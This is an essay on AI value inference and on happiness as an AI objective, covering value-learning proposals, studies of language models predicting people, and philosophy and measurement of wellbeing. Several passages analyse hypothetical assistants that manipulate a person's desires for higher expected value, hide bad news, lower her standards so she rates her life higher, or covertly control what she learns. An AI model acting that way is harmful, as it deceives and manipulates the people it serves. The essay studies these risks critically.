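Even an AI that interprets behaviour correctly can infer very little of what a person cares about. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx would not like a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour hasn't shown this. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. It gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because an AI that can bring about more outcomes has to predict what people think of more outcomes. Statistics can be used to predict which unfamiliar band a listener will enjoy, but not how she would feel about a catastrophe that has never happened to anyone.

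He proposes that machines infer values from other values. People want many things as a means to others, so someone who knows a person's basic wants and her beliefs can work out many of the rest. He gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. His example of Miriam and her flu vaccination shows how this works, with invented numbers. Suppose she values flu at −10 and staying well at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 30 per cent to 10. Her expected value is −3 without the vaccine and −1 with it, so the vaccination has an impact of 2. If she values the injection itself at −0.5, the vaccination is worth 1.5 to her overall. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would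 have no reason to get vaccinated.

Inverse reinforcement learning can miss this structure. A machine that sees Miriam get vaccinated may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, without inferring that she would also want people with flu to stay away from her. The elderly woman's assistant could use the structure to work out that she would hate to be locked out at night, even though that has never happened to her.

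The proposal eases one difficulty, but the one that Armstrong and Mindermann raised remains. A machine can infer Miriam's other wants only if they follow fairly rationally from her beliefs and her basic wants, which is itself a normative assumption. That assumption is good for flu vaccinations but less so for cake. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do about wants that rest on false beliefs. If someone smokes only because he thinks smoking is harmless, the machine can work out both what he wants and what he would want if he knew better, but the formula doesn't determine which it should serve.

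### How well language models predict people

Language models predict groups better than they predict individuals. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three models the backgrounds and earlier answers of people in a long-running survey panel, then compared the models' predictions with the same people's later answers. This information brought the overall spread of predicted answers closer to the real one, especially on stable attributes and values, but predictions for individuals remained limited.

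*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a large study of "digital twins", language models that are given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal details. The twins also tended to be too rational. An AI that assumed the woman with the cake was this rational would probably conclude that she loves cake.

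*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* cites an earlier study with what sounds like a much better result. That study built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on a general social survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat their answers 80 per cent of the time, a twin that is right 68 per cent of the time scores 85 per cent. Accuracy can also be high when a twin contains little information about the individual. If eight people in ten give the same answer to a question, a twin that always gives that answer is right 80 per cent of the time but can't identify the two who differ. Correlation is a harder test because it depends on differences between people, and an assistant for one particular woman needs information about how she differs from others.

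Wellbeing is closer to what her family wants to know. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could predict how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were with their lives. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a plain statistical regression. The gap of up to 0.43 points is roughly the effect of losing a job or getting married. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey. The language models were also small ones that developers have long since surpassed, so newer models may well do better.

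The pattern of errors is more worrying than their average size. The models were least accurate about the least satisfied people, the ones an assistant would most need to notice. All four models gave too little weight to how free people felt, which was strongly linked to satisfaction in the survey, and most gave too much weight to education. They also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjusting for individual circumstances, countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above, but the models mostly estimated differences of no more than half a point.

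Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on how similar the descriptions sounded. They gave the models fabricated research in which, for example, listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less so, then asked about people described in wording that fell between the two. Three of the four models shifted their predictions smoothly from one extreme to the other as the wording changed. A person who knew only the two fabricated findings might do the same, so the experiment is weaker evidence of shallow understanding than the models' errors about real people.

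A machine that talks to someone every day has more evidence to work from. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an AI companion for two weeks and compared its estimates of their emotions with their own reports over 1,093 sessions. The estimates matched people's reports of how pleasant and how in control they felt better than their reports of how agitated or calm they were. Whether people felt understood had little to do with the accuracy of the estimates. They felt understood when the companion explored their situation and acknowledged their emotions. The woman's evening score would therefore be a poor way to find out whether her assistant understands her.

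Agreement about a standard is harder to test than prediction, and the available studies test it only indirectly. *HEART* (2026) had language models and human evaluators compare pairs of replies to people in distress. The best models agreed with the humans on which reply was more empathetic about 78.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The models therefore share much of the human standard for an empathetic reply. This standard is narrower than the one the daughter uses for the bank's letter, since the kindest-sounding reply might not mention the letter.

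A machine may sometimes do better to ask people than to predict. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) argues that when a condition depends partly on how a person experienced something, her own account is more than a label for the machine to reproduce. A system that notices someone's late-night messages should mention them and ask whether social media has affected her sleep, rather than conclude that she sleeps badly. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* acknowledges that people can still be wrong about themselves, but human judges also learned more by asking than by imagining.

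### Would the machine care?

These results don't measure a model's motives. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) tried to measure them. Three leading models of the time outscored humans at spotting white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, but all the models tested scored well below humans on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings. The questionnaire is weak evidence about motives, because a model's answers about its feelings depend on how developers trained it to describe itself. It also doesn't measure whether the model acts on what it knows about the woman, which is what matters to her.

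Kaj Sotala's *preference fulfillment hypothesis* offers grounds for optimism. Sotala suggests that people constantly simulate one another to get through ordinary social life, and that kindness takes one small addition, which is finding it pleasant in itself when the simulated person gets what she wants. For example, someone who prefers chocolate is glad to buy vanilla for a friend who likes it better. An AI that follows instructions well must already simulate people, so most of what kindness requires would come with ordinary technical progress.

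Critics reply that the small component is the whole problem. A capable AI will also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, and one could equally say that it needs only a small addition to care about that. But nobody has specified the addition or shown that it would survive hard optimisation. Even if designers found the simulation inside a neural network, they would not know which reward function would make the network value what the simulated person wants.

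Beren Millidge's essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* describes how caring might arise without anyone adding it. A brain receives few direct rewards, so it learns a reward model that predicts how good or bad an unfamiliar situation would be. It also compresses its representations of situations, so "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" look similar to the reward model. If the model generalises smoothly, it will treat her pain as somewhat bad, even if the original rewards were entirely selfish. Millidge predicts that people should feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and they do. An AI with a learned reward model might come to care about people in the same way, though one that runs in a data centre may represent its own states very differently from ours. Like the psychopath of popular culture, an agent with a fixed utility function could simulate a person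 perfectly and feel nothing, because it never has to learn what is good.

Steven Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*. Tofu and feta look alike, and people pick up both with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. A child might make that mistake until the first bite, and then the reward model learns the difference. Byrnes argues that the same happens with other people. Someone who eats tofu tastes it and feels full, but tastes nothing and stays hungry when a friend eats it. The reward model learns to separate the two cases, and any concern that carried over from one to the other disappears. Byrnes accepts that people simulate others by default, but denies that they want good things for others by default. He thinks that lasting human kindness needs some specific evolved mechanism.

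One commenter pointed out that the correction might never come for a young social animal whose welfare depends on the welfare of those around it. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits once their situation changes. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child but started without hesitation when he was old enough. Another commenter described chuckling at an opponent's imagined dismay after a sudden comeback in a strategy game. This commenter presumably simulated the opponent's feeling accurately but felt the opposite.

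Byrnes has the stronger argument about accidental empathy, because an accurate learner should correct this sort of confusion. But designers can deliberately connect an assistant's motives to the woman's welfare. If training rewards the assistant when she is doing well, further learning will strengthen that connection. However, the assistant's motives will be tied to whatever the training actually measures, so Goodhart's law applies to them too.

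An assistant that did care about satisfying her wants would still have a reason to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a machine that is almost sure that wants it has implanted in someone don't count. Suppose it can satisfy the woman's present wants to a value of 6. It could instead persuade her to want something very easy to provide, worth 60 if the new want counts, while still satisfying her old wants to a value of 5.5. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the new want counts, persuading her has an expected value of 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 5.5, or about 8.2, so it persuades her. Sotala answers such worries by saying that true kindness respects people's wish to let their preferences develop in their own way. The daughter understands this without being told, but a machine would need some way to distinguish preferences that developed in that way from those it had implanted.

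## What could "happiness" mean as a target?

A family that doesn't trust an assistant to work out what the woman wants could tell it to make her happy instead, but the assistant would still need to know which quantity to raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes happiness as a state of mind, like depression or tranquillity, from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it, which philosophers now usually call *wellbeing*. Someone who says that Genghis Khan had a happy life because he got what he wanted is judging what makes a life good, so evidence that he was often in a bad mood wouldn't refute the claim.

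### Five candidates

A designer who writes "happiness" in a specification could mean a state of mind, which might be pleasure, emotional condition or satisfaction with life. The designer could also mean fulfilled desires or flourishing, which philosophers usually offer as accounts of wellbeing.

Hedonists about happiness say it is a person's balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. An assistant that followed him would have to increase the sum of intensity times duration over the rest of the woman's life, counting pains as negative. The case for this target is that pleasure seems good to nearly everyone who feels it, and it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoyed it.

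In *Happiness and pleasure* (2001), Daniel Haybron objects that many of the pleasures hedonists count have no plausible claim to be part of happiness. Eating a cracker is pleasant, for example, but it hardly makes anyone happier. In *On Being Happy or Unhappy* (2005), he identifies happiness with a person's emotional condition instead. One version of this view covers joy as opposed to sadness, absorption in what one is doing, and tranquillity or confidence. On this view, the assistant would have to improve the woman's underlying mood rather than just fill her day with treats. A deeply distressed person can keep busy enough to have mostly pleasant hours, broken by fits of tears when things go quiet, and hedonists may have to call her happy. Defenders of the emotional view add that moods affect more than passing pleasures do, including health, behaviour and the capacity to enjoy anything else.

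If happiness is satisfaction with one's life, the assistant has to get the woman to judge her life favourably as a whole. She can consider things that a sum of moments leaves out, such as whether her life is getting better or worse. She also sets the standard herself. An artist who suffers for her work and wouldn't live any other way can count as happy, because she cares about the work more than about her moods. But people's values don't determine how good a life has to be for them to be satisfied with it. Someone could reasonably be satisfied with a life she rates at two out of ten, or dissatisfied with anything below a nine.

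On the desire theory, a person's life goes better when something she wants comes about, and stronger desires count for more. An AI with this target would have to bring about what the person wants, whether or not she felt anything when it happened. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) reviews the arguments. One is that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about. The theory can also explain why its rivals are attractive. Nearly everyone wants pleasure, knowledge and friends, so all three look like universal goods.

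But people want things that never affect their lives. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. Few people would think that Parfit's life has gone better. A desire-based theory of wellbeing could count only the fulfilled desires that a person knows about, but then a spouse's secret affair would do no harm, and an AI assistant could protect someone's wellbeing by keeping bad news from them.

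Finally, objective standards treat some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, as good for a person whatever she feels or wants. Followers of Aristotle emphasize the exercise of human capacities. The assistant would have to increase these goods. The best argument for objective standards comes from cases where people want too little. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Many people think she is wasting her life even if she gets her wish. Defenders can also cite Aristotle's remark that we desire things because we think them good, not the other way round. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something they neither want nor enjoy is good for them. A common compromise is to count one of these goods only if the person also wants or enjoys it.

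### The same year, arranged in two ways

Suppose the assistant can arrange the woman's next year in one of two ways. In the quiet year, she stays at home with good food, television and weekly visits from her sister. In the book year, she writes a history of the street where she grew up, which she has wanted to do since she retired. This means cold mornings in an archive, a sore back and fewer visits. As an invented scoring, each pleasant waking hour is worth 2 points and each unpleasant one −1. The quiet year has 12 pleasant hours and 3 unpleasant ones a day, and the book year has 8 pleasant and 7 unpleasant.

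| Target | Quiet year | Book year | Better year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | 21 points a day | 9 points a day | Quiet |
| Emotional condition | Anxious whenever the television is off | Absorbed and calm, despite the aches | Book |
| Satisfaction, asked in December | 8 out of 10, because she is grateful for what she has | 6 out of 10, because reading about her neighbours' lives has raised her standards | Quiet |
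| Fulfilled desires | Her strongest wish goes unmet | She finishes the book | Book |
| Flourishing | More friendship | More knowledge and achievement | Depends on the weights |

An assistant that maximised pleasure would keep her at home. One that maximised fulfilled desires would book her a seat in the archive, and one with an objective list couldn't choose until someone had weighted the items on it. Learning more about the woman wouldn't determine which choice is right, because every row of the table describes her correctly. Psychologists often combine satisfaction with pleasant and unpleasant feelings under the name *subjective wellbeing*, but someone would have to decide how much satisfaction in December makes up for a sore back before a combined score could be used to rank the years.

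The targets also differ in real data. The encyclopedia entry *Happiness* describes a large global survey in which household income correlated at 0.44 with how people rated their lives, but at only 0.17 with positive feelings and −0.09 with negative ones. If those links are causal, an assistant has good reason to work on the woman's savings when its target is how she rates her life, but much less when its target is her mood.

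### Pleasure as people feel it and as they remember it

A designer who chooses pleasure as the target still has to define it. Bentham tended to treat it as a sensation, but eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no obvious feeling in common. Some philosophers therefore call an experience pleasant if the person wants it to continue. On that definition, the assistant could increase the woman's pleasure by changing which experiences she wants to continue. The definition also makes hedonism hard to distinguish from the desire theory.

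Philosophers also disagree about whether only the quantity of pleasure matters. In one thought experiment, a soul chooses between eighty years as a human and a life of any length as an oyster that feels one faint pleasure. If the human life is worth 1,000 points a year and the oyster's is worth 1 point, the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than 80,000 years. Some hedonists accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of a higher quality, and that no amount of a lower pleasure could match them. Critics reply that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, something besides pleasantness is good.

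Pleasure splits again over time. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels. People can report experienced utility at the time (instant utility) or look back and judge the whole episode (remembered utility). A moment-by-moment measure adds up the instant reports. If u(t) is how good the person feels at time t, the total is the area under the curve:

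U = ∫ u(t) dt

An hour of mild pain therefore counts for twice as much as half an hour of it, but people don't remember pain this way. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had patients record their pain during medical procedures, then asked how much total pain they had felt. Their answers correlated with the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

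The two measures can disagree. Suppose one patient's pain, minute by minute, is 4, 6, 8 and 7, and another's is 4, 6, 8, 7, 3 and 2. The second patient feels all the pain the first does, plus two more minutes of it, for a total of 30 against 25. But if patients remember pain as the average of the worst minute and the last, the first remembers 7.5 and the second remembers 5.

Redelmeier and colleagues (2003) tried this deliberately in a trial with 682 outpatients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. They randomly assigned half the patients to a slightly longer procedure, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short interval at the end. These patients ranked the colonoscopy as less unpleasant when comparing it with seven other bad experiences. Its average rank was 4.1, against 4.6 for the standard version, where 8 was the worst. They were also somewhat more likely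 to come back for another colonoscopy over the following years (the odds were 1.41 times as high). These effects are modest, but the trial took place in ordinary medical care, where they could affect people's health.

People may even choose the option with more pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), volunteers held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. They held the other in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. An assistant that minimised felt pain would overrule them and pick the shorter trial, while one that minimised remembered pain would add half a minute of milder discomfort to unpleasant appointments. The second policy might still do the woman more good if it got her to her next examination.

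Kahneman at first treated the moment-by-moment total as true happiness and people's later judgements as faulty estimates of it. By 2011 he had abandoned the view that only experienced happiness matters, calling it "not tenable" in an interview quoted in The Dish's *The Story Of Happiness* (2011). He had found that people feel best when they spend a lot of time with people they love, but are most satisfied when they reach conventional goals such as a high income and a stable marriage. People's long-term plans mostly serve those goals. Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy* reports his later conclusion that people "want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives".

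Kahneman's evidence is about what people pursue, not whether they are right to pursue it. A hedonist could answer that people are bad at predicting what they will enjoy, which Kahneman himself helped to establish. Nor did Kahneman declare satisfaction the correct target. He said he was baffled because his theory of wellbeing didn't match what people wanted for themselves.

### What the assistant can do to the target

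Pleasure, mood, satisfaction and desire all depend on what the woman is like as well as on what happens to her, and a capable assistant can change both.

People adapt to new circumstances, for instance. Early studies suggested that winning the lottery or becoming disabled affects happiness only briefly, and some researchers proposed that each person has a set point to which she returns. Most now think this was an exaggeration, and that disability and many other things can have lasting effects. But even partial adaptation complicates the assistant's task. If a better armchair stops giving pleasure after a month, the assistant has a reason to hold back improvements and release them slowly, or to keep cake scarce so that the woman goes on enjoying it. It can't simply ask her what will make her happy in the long run, because people underestimate how far they will adapt and exaggerate the importance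 of whatever they are thinking about (Kahneman and Sugden 2005).

Satisfaction is easier to raise, because the assistant can influence the standard by which a person judges their life. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis than before because he now values fortitude and gratitude more, even if he believes his life is going worse. An assistant could encourage the same shift in the woman by reminding her every evening of people who have less, which is a milder form of the flaw that Hibbard found in his own proposal.

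The desire theory has the same weakness, as Parfit's best-known example shows. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy immediately and for free. Suppose that satisfying each morning's craving adds 10 points to your wellbeing, and that frustrating your standing wish not to be an addict subtracts 3 points a day. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires minus frustrated ones, the drug makes your life better by 7 points a day, yet almost nobody would accept the offer.

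Parfit counted only *global* desires, which concern the shape of one's life as a whole. Most people want not to be addicts, and this desire would outrank their daily cravings. But some people never form global desires, and their lives still go well or badly. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person. An addict is disposed to seek the drug but doesn't find it attractive. This may solve the injection case, but not one where the woman sincerely enjoys what she was made to want.

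Another popular repair is to count what a person would want if they were fully informed. Someone with an undiagnosed allergy may long for cherry pie, but would probably lose the desire if they knew what it would do to them. However, a fully informed version of a person might have very different tastes from the actual person. James Griffin pointed out that someone might love caviar after the right training of their palate, but would not benefit from being served it now.

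Even without interference, desires change with time. Say the woman has wanted for years to spend her eightieth birthday in Venice, but comes to dread the trip as the day approaches. It seems right to let her stay at home, which suggests that past desires don't count. But if she would then regret it for the rest of her life, perhaps she should go. If future desires count, desires that an assistant has implanted may count too. R. M. Hare proposed counting only the desires a person has about the present moment. By that rule she should stay at home, but the rule gives no protection against Parfit's drug, because each morning the person craves a dose right then.

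An objective list avoids most of this problem because the assistant can't turn a craving into knowledge or friendship by making the woman want it more. But if the designers use such a list, she loses her authority over what is good for her.

### Is happiness all that people want?

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, tests whether anything matters to a person besides how her life feels from the inside. The machine would give you whatever experiences you liked best for the rest of your life, such as those of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You would not know that you were in it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If he is right, pleasure, mood and satisfaction can't be all that is good for us, since the machine could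 provide as much of each as you liked. The desire theory avoids this objection, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one.

But people may refuse for other reasons, such as reluctance to give up the life they have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice, asking participants whether they would leave a machine they had been living in all along. If contact with reality mattered most, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave. About half chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and about half did so even when told they were really rich artists. When told they were really prisoners, nearly nine in ten chose to stay.

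Dan Weijers argued that De Brigard's version still favours the familiar option, which is now the machine. In his own version, a stranger learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, so neither choice is more familiar. Participants judged which would be best for him, and their answers divided fairly evenly. Weijers concluded that the thought experiment, once such biases are reduced, gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters. Given these two studies, it is unsafe to treat refusal of Nozick's offer as a rejection of hedonism. But the studies don't vindicate hedonism either, since a hedonist should expect nearly everyone to choose the more pleasant life, and many participants did not.

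Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) argues that happiness is not the only thing we value. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would then make sure never to take them. He grants that happiness is involved in most of our decisions, but says that to reduce all value to happiness, one must show that it is the only consequence we care about. Someone who takes a painkiller to finish an essay wants both relief from the headache and a finished essay. Yudkowsky thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. A screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a locked room is worth nothing to him, because nobody is there to appreciate them.

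He adds that he cares whether people reach their state of mind by their own efforts or because some "external puppet master" arranged it, even if they never find out. He thinks this is important because agents may one day be powerful enough to adjust people's futures without their knowledge. The woman's assistant could have that power if it chose when her friends visited, what news she received and what she remembered of both.

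Toby, a hedonist, replied in the comments by distinguishing what people would do from what they should do. He rejects *psychological hedonism*, the claim that people ultimately aim at their own happiness. He believes instead that happiness, broadly understood, is the only thing that makes a person's life go well. For Toby, Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill is evidence about Yudkowsky's motives. He sees no contradiction in a person fighting to avoid the pill and yet having a better life if someone slipped it into their drink.

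He gives three reasons for his view. First, almost everything we want for ourselves makes us happier, and we usually wouldn't want it if it didn't. He suspects that people who say they still would have failed to imagine it without any happiness. Second, he thinks our lives can't go better or worse because of things that never affect our minds, such as what somebody does in private. If only mental states matter, happiness best explains why some are better than others. Third, the desire theory counts too much. If a husband and wife each want the other's life to go well, the theory seems to count each of them twice. It also counts desires that rest on mistakes, like wanting a Ferrari because one thinks it is safer. He suggests that excluding all the unsuitable desires leaves us with hedonism.

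Hedonists can also explain why the machine repels us. People who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it, because they can't lose themselves in a book or a game while checking whether they are enjoying it. We probably get more pleasure if we believe that reading and friendship are worthwhile in themselves. So even if hedonism were true, we should expect most people to have the intuition that Nozick relies on.

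This reply considerably weakens the experience machine objection. But we should expect the same intuition if friendship is worthwhile in itself, so the reply removes evidence against hedonism without supporting it. Toby's point about closed doors is weaker, because the people he needs to persuade, those who think a hidden affair harms the deceived spouse, will reject it. Another commenter asked how he would avoid the conclusion that we should put everyone in vats and stimulate their brains, or fill the universe with computers that simulate a person in bliss. A hedonist can accept that conclusion or argue that richer lives contain more happiness, but the second answer is a claim about engineering that might be false.

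An assistant whose only objective is the woman's happiness also has no basis for separating what would improve her life from what it should do. A human hedonist can think the pill would improve your life and still refuse to put it in your tea, because a theory of wellbeing doesn't by itself imply that anyone should interfere, and she has other principles, such as respect for your refusal. If the assistant's designers add such a principle, they concede that happiness shouldn't be its whole objective, even if happiness is the only thing that is good for the woman.

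### Ambiguous, vague or wrong

People who call happiness a bad objective for an AI may mean that the word is ambiguous, that it is vague in borderline cases, or that happiness is the wrong goal.

The word "happiness" is ambiguous because it refers to several different quantities. Even standard definitions have this problem. Parfit, as quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, defined hedonistic theories as those on which the best thing for someone is what would make his life "happiest". But a hedonist can resolve the ambiguity in one sentence by saying that he means the total of pleasure minus pain, moment by moment, as the person feels it.

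His definition is still vague, because "pleasure" has borderline cases. Haybron observes that sadness can sometimes be pleasant, so it isn't clear what score a wistful afternoon should get. Happiness may also have several dimensions that nobody can add up precisely. This does little harm in ordinary life, where the family can tell the woman's good days from her bad ones. But an assistant that searches for the highest possible score may arrive at states nobody has considered, such as a drowsy bliss in which she no longer recognises her daughter. The hedonist could remove the vagueness by stipulating a threshold or a pattern of brain activity, but he would then need a reason to think this exact quantity is what is good for her.

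A definition of happiness doesn't answer the objection that happiness is the wrong goal, and may make that objection easier to argue. The woman in the invented example could accept that the quiet year contains 4,380 more points of pleasure than the year of the book, and still choose the year of the book. The hedonist would have to persuade her that she was wrong about her own good, and he couldn't do that by defining pleasure more exactly.

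## Can happiness be measured, and what happens when a system maximises the measure?

Suppose the family chooses to define happiness as the pleasantness of the woman's days. The assistant can't observe pleasantness directly, so it has to estimate it from what she says or does, and then act to raise the estimate. Social scientists have worked for decades on how to make such estimates. They mostly don't have to worry about the effects of trying to raise them, because a survey researcher only records a score, while the assistant controls the heating, the post and when it asks the question.

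### Ways of asking

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. The average of their answers estimates the moment-by-moment quantity that Kahneman called experienced utility, and this estimate hardly depends on memory. However, the prompts are annoying, and people may ignore them at the moments that matter most, such as during a quarrel.

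In 2004, Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and colleagues introduced a cheaper substitute, the *day reconstruction method*, and tried it on 909 employed women in Texas. Participants divide the previous day into episodes. For each episode, they write down when it began and ended, what they were doing and with whom, and rate several feelings. Researchers can then weight each rating by the length of the episode. If the elderly woman gives 5 to an hour with her sister, 3 to three hours of television and 1 to half an hour of physiotherapy, her average is (5 + 9 + 0.5) / 4.5, or about 3.2. The method covers a whole day in one sitting, but it again relies on memory.

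On a life-satisfaction scale, people rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. The scale is popular with governments because it takes a single question. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) mentions that Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people such questions.

Whichever method researchers use, people have to turn a feeling with no obvious upper limit into a number on a short scale. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, calls the rule a person uses to do this their *reporting function*. It says the numbers can be taken at face value only if this function is linear and comparable. Linear means that going from 3 to 4 represents the same change in feeling as going from 8 to 9. Comparable means that a 7 represents the same level of feeling for different people and from year to year.

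### Why ordered answers do not determine an average

Answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" rank people by happiness but do not measure how far apart they are. Bond and Lang argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) that such answers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average.

Statisticians usually assume that each person has some underlying amount of happiness, and that these amounts are normally distributed (in a bell curve) within each group. In two hypothetical care homes, residents' happiness has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 at Ash House, and a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 2.25 at Birch House, where happiness varies more between residents. Residents answer "not too happy" if their happiness is below −0.5, "very happy" if it is above 1.5, and "pretty happy" in between.

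Now replace each resident's happiness, x, with eˣ. Nobody changes places, because the exponential of a larger number is always larger. If we also move the two cut-offs to e^−0.5 (about 0.61) and e^1.5 (about 4.48), every resident gives the same answer as before, so the survey contains no evidence about which scale is right. But the average of eˣ for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² is e^(μ + σ²/2). That comes to e¹ for Ash House and e^1.425 for Birch House, and the ranking of the two homes reverses:

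| | Ash House | Birch House |
|---|---|---|
| "Not too happy" | 16% | 30% |
| "Pretty happy" | 68% | 49% |
| "Very happy" | 16% | 21% |
| Average on the original scale | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average after taking exponentials | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The exponential stretches the top of the scale. Going from 0 to 1 on the original scale adds 1.7 on the new one, and going from 2 to 3 adds 12.7. About 3.6 per cent of Birch House residents are above 3, compared with 0.6 per cent at Ash House, and these few people raise the Birch House average. A much gentler stretch would also reverse the ranking. If we use e^(cx) instead of eˣ, any c above 0.32 is enough. No value of c would reverse the ranking if the two variances were exactly equal, but they rarely are in real groups.

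Two groups can be ranked without assuming anything about the distributions only under extreme conditions. With just two possible answers, everybody in one group would have to say "happy" and everybody in the other "unhappy". In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang went back to nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, comparisons between countries, and the U-shaped relation between happiness and age. They found that none met the conditions, and that plausible transformations reversed the standard results. They also tested whether different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently found that they don't. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that countries wanting to look beyond economic output should focus on indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental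 damage.

The objection still matters if the assistant serves only one woman. The two care homes become two ways of arranging her year, and each resident becomes one evening. The Ash House year is steady, while the Birch House year has more wonderful evenings and more awful ones. Even if she answered honestly every night, her answers would not determine which year has the higher average happiness.

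### Do people use the scale evenly?

Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing medians. Stretching a scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so Ash House stays ahead, with 1.65 against 1.35 after taking exponentials. This works for a survey but would be a bad objective. An assistant that maximised the woman's median evening could let almost half of her evenings become wretched without lowering the median.

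A more ambitious reply is that the numbers people report are close to linear. Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. They compared how satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. Some of the margins were tiny. In Germany, for example, satisfaction with housing explained 9.1 per cent of the variation in who moved, and the economic and social facts explained 8.9 per cent.

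The shape of the relationship matters more for Bond and Lang's objection. Each extra point of satisfaction went with a roughly equal fall in the chance of leaving. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people sense a reliable scale within themselves, though nobody knows how. But a straight line between scores and actions shows that scores are linear in feeling only if actions are too. If happiness were the exponential of the score, and people left their jobs according to the logarithm of their happiness, the graph would look the same.

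Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, in *Discourse on measurement* (2025), argue that a happiness score's ability to predict outcomes doesn't show that it measures happiness. The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought probably predicts arthritis and heart disease, because it is correlated with age, but it doesn't measure health. This comparison is a little unfair to Kaiser and Oswald, who also compared people with their own averages over time, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits such as year of birth. It is also hard to see why job dissatisfaction would predict leaving the job unless the score captured something about how people felt. But Pedersen and colleagues are right that this evidence doesn't establish a unit of happiness. They single out a published claim that cash recipients in poorer countries gained three times more happiness than those in richer ones. The claim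 treats happiness as a quantity like length, and they know of no evidence for treating it that way.

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) found that the time people take to answer a question about their happiness provides information that the answer leaves out. People who are very happy choose "happy" faster than people who are only just happy. In an online survey of about 8,000 people, they asked a first question and then a follow-up that split people with the same answer into more and less extreme groups. The more extreme group had answered the first question faster in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level in 25 of them.

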